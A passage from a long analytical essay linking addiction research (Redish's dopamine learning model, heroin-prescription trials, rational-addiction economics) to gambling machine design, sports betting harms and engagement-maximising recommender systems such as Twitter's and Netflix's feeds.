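error = the larger of (reward − current value + D) and D

When D is 0.5, the first dose now produces an error of 1.5 and a value of 0.15. The value passes 1 on the eleventh dose. From then on, the first quantity in the rule is smaller than D, so the error stays at 0.5 and each dose adds 0.05 to the value.

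| Doses or rewards so far | Value of the ordinary reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 61 | 1.00 | 3.53 |
| 211 | 1.00 | 11.03 |

After 200 more doses, the drug's value is about 11 and still climbing, although the reward is the same size as on the first day. Most of this growth depends on the assumption that the error can never fall below D. If D merely added to the reward, the drug's value would level off at 1.5, as it would for any slightly better treat.

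Redish states that the error signal is not pleasure, and suggests that the learned value corresponds more closely to wanting than to liking. In the model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its value. Offered the drug or an alternative worth 3, a simulated user who values the drug at 1 picks it a quarter of the time. Once the drug's value has reached 11, the user picks it nearly four times out of five. A better alternative still makes the user less likely to pick the drug, but it has to be much better. Redish thought this might explain why clinics that reward abstinence with vouchers have some success, but not complete success. The model also implies that users should respond less to price as they gain experience with the drug.

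Redish doubted that any brain could store a value that grew without limit, so he also tried a version of the model in which dopamine became 1 per cent less effective with each dose. In the worked example, the drug's value would then level off a little above 5, still far more than the reward warrants.

### Tests of the learning model

The model makes a risky prediction about an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. With cocaine, D produces an error every time, so the rat should learn about the light too.

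Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this with rats that poked their noses into a hole for injections of cocaine. For five sessions, one group heard a tone with every injection and the other heard nothing. Both groups then got the tone and a light together with each injection. Afterwards, only rats in the second group would press a lever to turn on the light. The tone had blocked the first group's learning about the light, as it would have with food, so the model's prediction was wrong.

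A second test measured the activity of dopamine neurons directly. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one tone predicted sugar, another predicted remifentanil and a third predicted nothing. If drugs keep raising the value of the cues that predict them, as Redish's account holds, dopamine neurons should respond more to the remifentanil tone than to the sugar tone. The study found no significant difference in 21 neurons, even though the rats would work much harder for the drug than for the sugar. Compared with neurons in rats that had never received an opioid, those in exposed rats responded more strongly to the sugar tone and even to the tone that predicted nothing. The drug seemed to have made the whole system more excitable, which is closer to sensitisation than to Redish's account. However, Redish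 built the model around cocaine, so a result with an opioid does not rule it out.

The rule also implies that a drug's value would keep rising even if a severe shock immediately followed the drug, because the error can never fall below D. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) criticises earlier models for this, because animals new to a drug do respond to punishment and become insensitive to it only after long use. Its own model reproduces that change by letting the brain's planning and habit systems value the drug differently. The model also allows blocking, as does *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), which revises Redish's equations so that long exposure raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal.

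One of Redish's predictions has held up better. A cocaine user's dopamine should rise twice, once at the signal for the drug and again at the drug itself, whereas a fully expected natural reward produces only the first rise. Researchers have recorded both rises in rats, though *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review, describes the tests in humans as more equivocal. The general idea also survives: a system that learns from a corrupted signal can come to pursue something far more than its reward warrants. By 2008, Redish was treating addiction as a set of different failures in decision-making, of which a corrupted error signal is only one (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*).

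### Who becomes addicted

All three theories explain how a person could become addicted, but most people who try most drugs do not. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, and cocaine*, by Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), estimates from a large survey of American adults that 68 per cent of nicotine users eventually meet the clinical criteria for dependence, compared with 23 per cent of alcohol users, 21 per cent of cocaine users and 9 per cent of cannabis users. Robinson and Berridge put the figure for heroin at 25 to 40 per cent.

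Nicotine has the highest rate, yet Robinson and Berridge cite it as a drug that is not strongly pleasurable. The order would be hard to explain if pleasure caused addiction. But cigarettes were cheap, legal and easy to smoke twenty times a day, so the rates reflect the circumstances of use as well as the chemistry. They also depend on who the users are. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain go on to problematic use, a small fraction of the rate among people who seek out heroin.

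Laboratory animals show a similar spread even though their circumstances are nearly identical. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, trained 35 mice to press a lever for cocaine, then gave them the same kind of foot-shock test that Yang and colleagues used with light. Eight mice kept pressing as before, and 27 cut back sharply. The 23 per cent that persisted is close to the one in five human cocaine users who eventually become addicted. The match may be partly luck, since a stronger shock would presumably have stopped more mice.

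Pascoli and colleagues could not have identified the eight mice in advance. Before the shocks began, those mice had taken no more cocaine than the others and had been no more willing to work for it. Afterwards, they differed from the others in having a strengthened connection between a region at the front of the brain and one involved in selecting actions.

The best-known evidence that addiction depends on surroundings comes from the Vietnam War. Heroin there was cheap, pure and easy to find, and the US government feared that soldiers would bring their addictions home. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St Louis, led a team that interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and a fifth had become addicted. In the first year at home, only about 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again.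 Within three years 12 per cent had relapsed, usually for a short time. Around half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again after returning, but most of them did not become addicted again.

These veterans had left behind the war and everything they associated with heroin, and at home the drug was expensive and hard to get. An addict who leaves a clinic usually returns to the same street and the same friends. The findings count against the belief that everyone who becomes dependent on heroin stays addicted for life, but because of these differences they do not show that heroin addiction is generally easy to escape. Robinson and Berridge can reply that reminders of the drug trigger sensitised wanting, and that the veterans met few such reminders. They also suggest that many people who stop easily were never strongly sensitised. That reply needs an independent way to tell who is sensitised,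 since otherwise any easy recovery would fit the theory.

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press a lever for methamphetamine or heroin, then offered them a choice between the drug and a minute with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat. This held at different doses, in both sexes, and even among the rats that scored highest on a test modelled on psychiatric criteria for addiction. Weeks of choosing social contact also prevented the rise in methamphetamine craving that normally follows abstinence.

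When Venniro's team delayed the company, or paired it with a shock, more rats went back to the drug. This limits how far the result applies to people, because addiction often drives away the friends and relatives who would provide the alternative, and friendships are slow to rebuild. But the result does suggest that animals in the classic experiments took drugs compulsively partly because they had nothing else to do in their cages.

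### Heroin on prescription

Street heroin is expensive, illegal and of unpredictable strength, so the harm heroin users suffer is a poor measure of what the drug itself does to them. Several countries have tested having doctors supply the drug. *Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction* (Oviedo-Joekes et al., 2009) reported a Canadian trial in long-term users for whom earlier treatment had failed. Some participants injected pharmaceutical heroin (diacetylmorphine) in a clinic up to three times a day, and others took methadone by mouth. After a year, 88 per cent of the heroin group were still in addiction treatment or had stopped using illicit drugs, compared with 54 per cent of the methadone group. Illicit drug use or other illegal activity had fallen substantially for 67 per cent of the heroin group and 48 per cent of the methadone group.

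A larger Dutch trial by Wim van den Brink and colleagues (2003) enrolled 549 people who were already on methadone and doing badly. About half of those who also received heroin improved substantially in their health or social life over the year, compared with fewer than a third of those who stayed on methadone alone. When the doctors then stopped the heroin, 94 of the 115 patients who had benefited from it got worse quickly.

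The patients in these trials were still addicted, but many of them lived better. Much of the damage people blame on heroin must therefore come from the cost of buying it, the crimes committed to pay for it and the uncertainty about what is in it. The trials don't show exactly how much, because the comparison groups received methadone rather than being left to buy heroin on the street, and the clinics also offered daily contact with nurses. The drug itself also caused harm in the Canadian trial, where ten patients overdosed and six had seizures after injections, with staff on hand to treat them.

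In the analogy with AI, the harm surrounding street addiction therefore cannot all be attributed to stimulating a reward system. A machine that supplied a drug free, pure and on time would remove much of that harm, but its users might remain just as attached to the drug. The trials focused on health, crime and drug use, so they provide little evidence about how much the patients enjoyed the drug.

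### Rational addiction and its critics

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that an addict can be following a consistent plan. In their model, past use builds up a stock that wears off slowly. A larger stock makes the user worse off overall, through poor health or tolerance, but increases the benefit of one more dose. With invented numbers, a newcomer's well-being might be 10 without the drug and 12 with it, while a heavy user's might be 3 without and 8 with, so the heavy user is worse off either way but gains 5 from the dose instead of 2. The consumer in the model foresees all this and starts only if the benefits outweigh the later losses, giving less weight to losses further in the future.

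If this is right, an addict's choices still show what is best for the addict from that point on. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, and that some turned to a drug because of a divorce or bereavement. But on their account, taking the drug away would make these people even unhappier, and the case for taxes or bans has to rest on harm to others.

The theory implies that smokers will cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found this pattern in American cigarette sales in 1994. Ten years later, M. Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to milk, eggs and oranges, and those also appeared to be rationally addictive. Any product whose sales change slowly from year to year tends to look addictive under this test, so the cigarette result is weak support for the theory.

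Redish proposed a different test. If addiction is irrational in the way the learning model describes, users should become less sensitive to price as they gain experience. People do respond less to the price of drugs than to that of most other rewards, but this is limited evidence for the learning model, because Becker and Murphy also expect a small response to price in the short run and a large one only over years.

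The theory is less able to explain why people restrain themselves. A smoker who throws away a full packet, or a drinker who takes a medicine that makes alcohol sickening, is trying to stop themselves from smoking or drinking later. The consumer in Becker and Murphy's model has no reason to do this, because their later choices always fit their original plan. One explanation is that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so a smoker who prefers in the morning not to smoke that evening wants to smoke when evening comes. Redish points out that people and other animals do discount delayed rewards in this uneven way, and criticises Becker and Murphy's model for assuming steady discounting.

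B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave another explanation in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). Their user is usually in a "cold" state and chooses sensibly, but reminders of the drug can trigger a "hot" state in which the user takes it whatever the consequences. Past use makes the hot state more likely. Knowing this, the user may avoid certain bars or enter a clinic while still cold. Bernheim and Rangel drew on the neuroscience of wanting and liking, and treated drug-taking in the hot state as a mistake. An observer who wants to know what is good for the user should therefore consult the cold choices and discard the hot ones. (Economists have since built similar models, with two selves in one person, for media use.)

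The two accounts lead to different policies. A tax on drugs makes Becker and Murphy's addict worse off. Bernheim and Rangel are also wary of high taxes, but their reason is that someone in the hot state buys the drug anyway and has less money for everything else. They see more promise in cheaper treatment and in removing the reminders that trigger that state.

*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier* (2005), by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, compared happiness surveys from American states and Canadian provinces before and after changes in tobacco tax. People likely to smoke reported being happier when the tax went up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that smokers were already doing what was best for them, and it suggests that some of them welcomed a push to stop. However, self-reported happiness is a rough measure of how well a person's life is going.

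Theorists disagree partly over whether to call addiction "compulsive". Some argue that it is a choice like any other, since addicts respond to prices, threats and rewards, and often decide when to use. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts are not like a man carried off by the wind, Aristotle's example of compulsion. They compare addiction to starvation, since a starving person can refuse food a few times, but few could refuse it at every opportunity for months. On this view, craving influences what addicts choose, so an addict's choosing a drug does not show that it was good for them.

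Bernheim and Rangel's approach has its own danger, because someone has to decide which choices were mistakes. A drinker who tells a doctor on Monday that drinking on Saturday was a mistake may just be saying what doctors like to hear, and the ten-year study of drinkers suggests that the drinker probably enjoyed it. An official who disapproves of drinking could label every drink a hot choice. To avoid this, the observer needs evidence beyond the choices, such as whether the person enjoyed the drug, whether they had tried to stop, and what they did when something better was available.

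## Gambling machines and betting apps

Gambling machines can addict people much as drugs do, without putting any chemical into the body. Unlike heroin, they were also designed to keep people using them. Engineers and casino managers adjusted reels, sounds, seats and payouts by hand and watched the takings, long before social media companies used machine learning for similar work. The casinos' efforts were very successful. Slot machines brought in about 63 per cent of Nevada casinos' revenue, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017).

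### Time on device

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent more than a decade studying machine gambling in Las Vegas, interviewing gamblers and the people who built the machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes an industry that measured its success by "time on device", meaning how long a customer stayed at a machine.

Casinos had a financial reason to measure playing time. Suppose a machine keeps 10 cents of every dollar staked, and a player makes 600 one-dollar spins an hour. The casino earns about $60 an hour on average, whether the machine returns the other $540 as one big prize or as hundreds of small ones. Small prizes make a player's cash last longer, so the player stays longer and the casino earns more in total. Faster play also raises the casino's hourly earnings, and play sped up as buttons replaced levers and credits replaced coins. Practised video poker players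 could finish a hand every few seconds.

The gamblers Schüll interviewed often said they played to stay in "the zone" rather than to win. In this state of absorption, they stopped noticing time, their worries and other people. Some resented a jackpot because it interrupted them, and most winnings went back into the machine.

This looks like wanting without liking, since these players felt a strong pull to continue and cared little about the prize. But they may have been playing for the zone itself. Some psychologists call a similar state "dark flow" and describe it as pleasurable but harmful. Some of Schüll's other players seem to have valued the zone mainly as relief from grief or anxiety. Relief may also be why Heath's suicidal patient B-19 kept pressing his button.

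Interviews cannot show which description is right. Schüll met many of the gamblers through self-help groups, so they were looking back on gambling they already saw as a disaster. Someone who plays for an hour a month might describe it differently. The interviews are still good evidence that these players did not keep playing for the money. To separate the urge to play from enjoyment of the game, a researcher has to ask people about both while they play.

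### Unpredictable rewards

A variable-ratio schedule rewards an action after a number of repetitions that varies around an average. A pigeon on such a schedule might get food after 2 pecks, then 9, then 4. Slot machines use a similar schedule, called random-ratio, in which every play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results.

Both schedules make behaviour persistent because a player learns little from a losing run. When one play in five pays at random, there is about an 11 per cent chance that any ten plays will all lose. If every play had always paid, a single loss would show that something had changed. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, had students play a simple game that paid out on one play in five and then, without warning, stopped paying. Many played more than 100 more times, at 5 cents a play, losing money they had already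 earned.

Under the standard learning rule, which Redish adapted for cocaine, unpredictable payouts keep wins surprising without making the learned value of a play rise indefinitely. Suppose a play pays 5 units one time in five and otherwise nothing. The learned value settles at around 1, the average payout. Each win then produces an error of about +4 and each loss an error of about −1. These errors cancel out over time, so the value does not climb without limit as it does for Redish's drug.

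The same rule predicts that people will quit once they have to pay for each spin, because a machine that returns 90 cents on the dollar loses them an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. An unpredictable schedule can explain why players sit through losing runs, but not why they value a losing game. Either they get something from playing besides money, as Schüll's gamblers said, or they overestimate how much they are getting back.

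### Losses disguised as wins

Modern machines encourage that misjudgement. Older slot machines had a single line on which symbols had to match. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* describes newer ones that let a player bet on 20 or more lines at once. A player might stake a dollar by putting 5 cents on each of 20 lines. If one line matches and pays 30 cents, the machine flashes its lights and plays music even though the player has lost 70 cents.

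Suppose that of ten such spins, six pay nothing, three pay 30 cents and one pays $5. The player has staked $10 and got back $5.90. The machine has signalled a win four times, although only one spin paid more than the $1 staked on it.

Players often react to disguised losses as if they were wins. Psychologists measure arousal by skin conductance, which rises with sweat. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* describes an experiment by Mike Dixon and colleagues in which novices had the same skin response to disguised losses as to real wins, and a weaker one to ordinary losses. People who bet on every available line get more disguised losses than wins.

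The sound seems partly responsible for players treating disguised losses as wins. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play two versions of a realistic simulator. One played its usual cheerful sounds after disguised losses, and the other played a negative sound after both disguised and ordinary losses. Players normally pause after a win before spinning again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

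Barton and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of disguised losses and found that players generally overestimated how much they were winning. Nine of the studies came from Canada, so more studies from elsewhere would be useful. The main finding is still quite secure, because skin responses, pauses and players' own estimates all support it. It also complicates the comparison with drugs, because a player who enjoys the music after losing 70 cents may be feeling real pleasure based on a false belief, which is different from craving something without enjoying it.

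### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. A basketball player who nearly scores can use the miss to adjust the next shot, but a slot machine player can learn nothing useful from a near miss because a random number generator picks the result of every spin. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing anyway, at no cost to the machine's owner. Manufacturers' design documents show that some machines produce near misses far more often than chance would.

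Several of the experiments that Barton and colleagues reviewed asked players how they felt. Players tended to rate near misses as less pleasant than wins, and in some studies as less pleasant than ordinary losses, but near misses also made them keener to continue. This is some of the most direct evidence that wanting can rise while liking falls in people without electrodes, drugs or a gambling problem. In one study, however, players found some kinds of near miss more pleasant than other losses.

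The effect of near misses on how long people play is much less certain. In an often-cited 2001 experiment, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups of players near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins. They then removed all wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The averages were about 6, 10 and 7 spins, which suggested that 30 per cent was the most effective rate. But the numbers varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. Ghezzi and colleagues tried to replicate the result in three experiments. Only one found any effect of the near-miss rate, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66 per cent.

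Another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, found that people played longer when near misses continued after the wins had stopped. In the first part of the study, though, every win came right after a near miss. Nine of the 12 near misses were followed by a win, so players had a 75 per cent chance of winning on the spin after a near miss. This gave them a good reason to keep going, which they would not have on a real machine.

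Pisklak and colleagues removed this flaw and found no clear effect. Eight pigeons pecked for food on a simplified slot machine, which then stopped giving food and showed extra near misses or extra "far misses" instead. In one version, the birds pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version, they averaged 678 pecks with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference among the 178 students who played long enough to be tested.

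Pisklak and colleagues then tested the method used in these studies, which is to count plays after the wins have stopped. They taught pigeons that one coloured signal meant food, and the birds soon pecked almost exclusively at that signal. Yet when the food stopped, the pigeons persisted no longer when they saw the signal on 80 per cent of trials than when they saw it on 20 per cent. The method may therefore be a poor way to detect the effect of near misses. This weakens both the failed replications and the original findings.

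Barton and colleagues thought the evidence justified Queensland's ban on deliberately designing near misses into games. The ban is easier to justify as a way to stop manufacturers misleading players than as a way to reduce the time people spend at machines.

### Sports betting on the phone

Betting apps let people gamble on their phones and use notifications, as social media apps do, to bring them back. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states. By early 2026, 38 states allowed people to bet by phone. Because states legalised it at different times, economists could compare changes in household finances between states that had legalised it and states that had not.

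*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that legalising sports betting increased spending at online sportsbooks about tenfold. The share of people who bet in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points. The share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7 per cent. This increase was clearest for car loans and credit cards among people under 40.

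If the new bettors account for the whole increase, dividing 0.31 by 3.1 per cent implies that their rate of serious arrears rose by about 10 percentage points, roughly double the usual rate. Goss and Mangrum warn that this calculation is rough. The result may well be too high, because surveys find that 10 to 15 per cent of adults bet online over a whole year, and spreading the harm over more people makes it smaller for each. The same division gives an implausible 41 points for counties just across the border from a legal state, where few people took up betting but arrears rose by an estimated 0.18 points, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

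The published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, by Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues, reports much larger effects. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after a state legalised any sports betting, and by about 12 points when a state that already had in-person betting added online betting. An earlier version put the fall with online betting at about 2.7 points, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to believe that betting alone caused a 12-point fall. If a tenth of adults bet, their scores would have to fall by an average of 120 points to lower the state average that much. Hollenbeck and colleagues also found more bankruptcies, whereas Goss and Mangrum found no clear increase. The studies found that legal betting left more people behind on their debts, but their estimates of the damage differ widely.

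Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2026) found in *Gambling Away Stability* that households paid for their bets by saving less, rather than by cutting back on other gambling or shopping. The effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. STPP (2026), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, cites an estimate that each extra dollar of online betting reduced net savings by 99 cents overall, and by $3.07 in low-savings households.

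Some of these bettors may have been trying to make money rather than satisfy a craving. Semafor, reporting on a study of more than 180,000 households, notes that a sizeable share of bettors see betting as an investment strategy. Accurate information about the odds might help them more than treatment for addiction would, because they still care about money, whereas Schüll's gamblers had stopped caring about it.

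Other recent studies suggest harm that credit reports don't capture. *Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) estimates that legalisation in nine states left 284,000 more households without enough food, mainly because of financial distress. *Johns Hopkins Study Ties Legal Online Sports Betting to Up to 7.2%* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a rise in prescriptions and outpatient diagnoses for depression and anxiety among people insured through their employers. These studies can show that betting harmed some households, but none of them measured how much people enjoyed it.

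### Heavy gamblers and gambling disorder

A small number of customers provide much of the industry's income. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for around 40 per cent of spending on gambling machines, with a plausible range of about 20 to 60 per cent. Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* recounts a Wall Street Journal finding that the betting app company PointsBet made 70 per cent of its profits in one year from 0.5 per cent of its customers. That figure overstates how concentrated the betting was, because customers who win reduce a company's profits and so increase the share that comes from the biggest losers. Some big losers are simply rich. Still, a company that makes most of its profits from so few customers has a strong financial reason not to help its heaviest users stop.

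Gambling disorder is rare in the general population. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), estimates that 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of people have it in a given year, and surveys that define problem gambling more broadly give figures above 1 per cent. It is much more common among people who use the riskier products. Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling* cites a study in which 16 per cent of online sports gamblers met the clinical criteria. The products may cause some of that difference, but people prone to gambling problems may also seek them out.

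To diagnose gambling disorder, a clinician looks for at least four of nine signs within a year. They include needing to bet more for the same excitement, becoming restless when trying to cut down, repeatedly failing to stop, returning to win back losses, and lying about gambling. None of the signs concerns whether the person still enjoys gambling, so a diagnosis is evidence of lost control and harm but not of lost pleasure.

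The American Psychiatric Association had classified pathological gambling as an impulse-control disorder since 1980. In DSM-5, it moved the condition to the chapter on addictions, alongside alcohol and opioids, because research had found that gambling and drug problems have similar symptoms, involve similar activity in the brain's reward system and often occur in the same people. The cases of Parkinson's patients who began gambling compulsively while taking drugs that mimic dopamine are consistent with the reward system's involvement.

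Gambling was the only behavioural addiction the association accepted in 2013. It judged that there was too little research on excessive shopping, exercise or sex to establish what symptoms an addiction would have or how it would develop. Without such research, a clinician could easily mistake a passion for an illness. Gambling was easier to assess because clinicians had been treating it for decades and other people can check the debts it leaves. The association listed internet gaming as a condition for further study, while the World Health Organization included gaming disorder in its own manual, ICD-11. Neither manual recognises social media addiction, and researchers still dispute whether it exists.

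## Recommender systems that maximise engagement

Recommender systems assemble each user's social media feed. A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly, and companies usually set it to maximise engagement. It can learn from every tap and fit its next selection to one person, whereas a particular slot machine gives every player the same odds and sounds.

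### How software ranks a feed

For each post it might show a user, the software estimates the probability that the user will respond in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen for that response, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of response in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

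Suppose a company weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a stay of two minutes or more at 5. Three posts might then score as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Post | Like | Reply | Long stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news about a job | 30% | 2% | 5% | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| A guide to choosing a mortgage | 10% | 1% | 15% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.95 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 5% | 8% | 10% | 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.35 |

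The insult comes first, mostly because the user is likely to reply to it. A user who is about to buy a flat would probably say the mortgage guide was most worth seeing, but the formula has no term for that opinion. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the guide would come first with 0.86, ahead of the insult with 0.63 and the friend's news with 0.57.

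### The impulsive self and the reflective self

A formula like this treats each response as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest finishes the second bowl too, and goes home wishing the host had put the chips somewhere else. The host meant well but inferred the guest's preferences from their behaviour.

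Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and the impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, which they call moreishness, the item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay in the feed.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it remains interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, called the span. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on an outside option worth W.

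A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, so a span of 0.8 gives five items, each with a net benefit of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but keeps going until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

time spent = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

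utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Time spent is measured in items, and utility is how much better off the reflective self is than if it had done something else. If using the app would give negative utility, the user never opens it, so time spent and utility are both zero. In the next table, W is 1 and the values of the other parameters are invented.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Utility |
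|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| More valuable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| More valuable, with a longer span | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 9 | 11 |

In this model, a company could lengthen sessions from six items to nine by making its content more moreish, which would cost users three-quarters of the benefit, or by offering better content with a longer span, which would nearly triple the benefit. The company could not tell from session length which of these had happened. Value on its own does not lengthen a session, although it does affect whether the user visits at all.

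As moreishness rises from the starting point, sessions get longer until p reaches five-sixths. The average session then lasts ten items, and the wasted time exactly cancels the benefit. If p rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The company would see its engagement figures improve steadily until users suddenly deleted their accounts.

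The company in the model wants only to make users better off, but it cannot observe their utility, so it maximises time spent. An altruistic outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. Replacing a firm's profit motive with good intentions would therefore not solve the problem unless the firm also found a better way to learn what users value.

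Engagement can be misleading even when the impulsive self plays no part (p = 0). Suppose a cooking site has a short course with a span of 0.8 and a value of 2 per video. Users watch five videos on average and gain 5. If the site stretches out the course, raising the span to 0.9 and lowering the value to 1.2, users watch ten videos on average because it takes longer to get what they came for, and they gain only 2.

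In other cases maximising engagement works well. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the longest sessions are close to the best ones. Their poster gives the example of calculus tutorials, where they think the most-watched video might simply be the best. A little moreishness can even come with a benefit, because things that are hard to put down are often good. Suppose that, in the example with a span of 0.8, raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises the value of each item from 2 to 2.4. Utility then rises from 5 to 6. If value keeps rising at the same rate, any further increase in p lowers utility, which reaches zero when p is about 0.9.

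The model is less alarming than its use in arguments about addictive technology might suggest. In the model, the reflective self can foresee a bad session and stay away, so nobody who chooses freely whether to visit ends up worse off on average than if the platform did not exist. Schüll's gamblers did not have this protection, and Kleinberg and colleagues mention that it can fail when a friend sends a link to a video, which draws the user in before the reflective self can refuse. They also acknowledge that moreishness leaves out part of what makes a drug addictive, which is that past use changes what a person gets from later use.

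The model also treats the reflective self's view as the person's real preference. Moreishness measures whether someone carries on, not whether they enjoy it. If a user laughs through an extra half-hour of silly videos after their reflective self has lost interest, the model treats that time as wasted. A hedonist about welfare would judge the half-hour by how much the user enjoyed it.

### What Twitter's ranking did

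Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranked feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

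Participants preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), a very small difference. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore increased use while barely improving how well the feed matched what people said they wanted to see.

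The emotional effects were larger. Ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier by 0.27. For political tweets, the figures were 0.75 and 0.37. Ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about people on the other political side. But readers felt slightly happier as well, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their sadness and anxiety also rose, although the researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since people presumably return to things that make them feel good.

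On average, people liked the ranked feed about as much as the alternative, and it evoked both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. These findings do not fit a picture of users joylessly scrolling through things they dislike. The gap between what people used and what they endorsed was clearest in politics.

The method could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Participants had to read and judge about 20 tweets, whereas people normally scroll past most of what they see. They were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed was an imperfect comparison, because the ranked feed had already been influencing whom people followed, possibly for years. The survey recorded reactions on a single day, so it cannot show whether they lasted.

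### What Netflix's recommendations did

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of a narrower question. It uses a statistical model, fitted to the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States who could choose from about 7,000 films and series, to estimate how much people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations differently. Viewing would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to the kind of method it had used ten years earlier, by 12 per cent if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random.

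These figures are the model's estimates, because Netflix did not switch millions of people to random recommendations. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix showed some users more or fewer titles of certain kinds. The model's predictions of which titles people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

When Netflix recommends a title to an average user, the chance that they will watch it roughly triples. But exposure alone explains only about 7 per cent of the difference in viewing between people who are recommended a title and an average user who isn't. About 51 per cent comes from tastes those people already had. The other 42 per cent comes from targeting, which is Netflix recommending a title to people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect.

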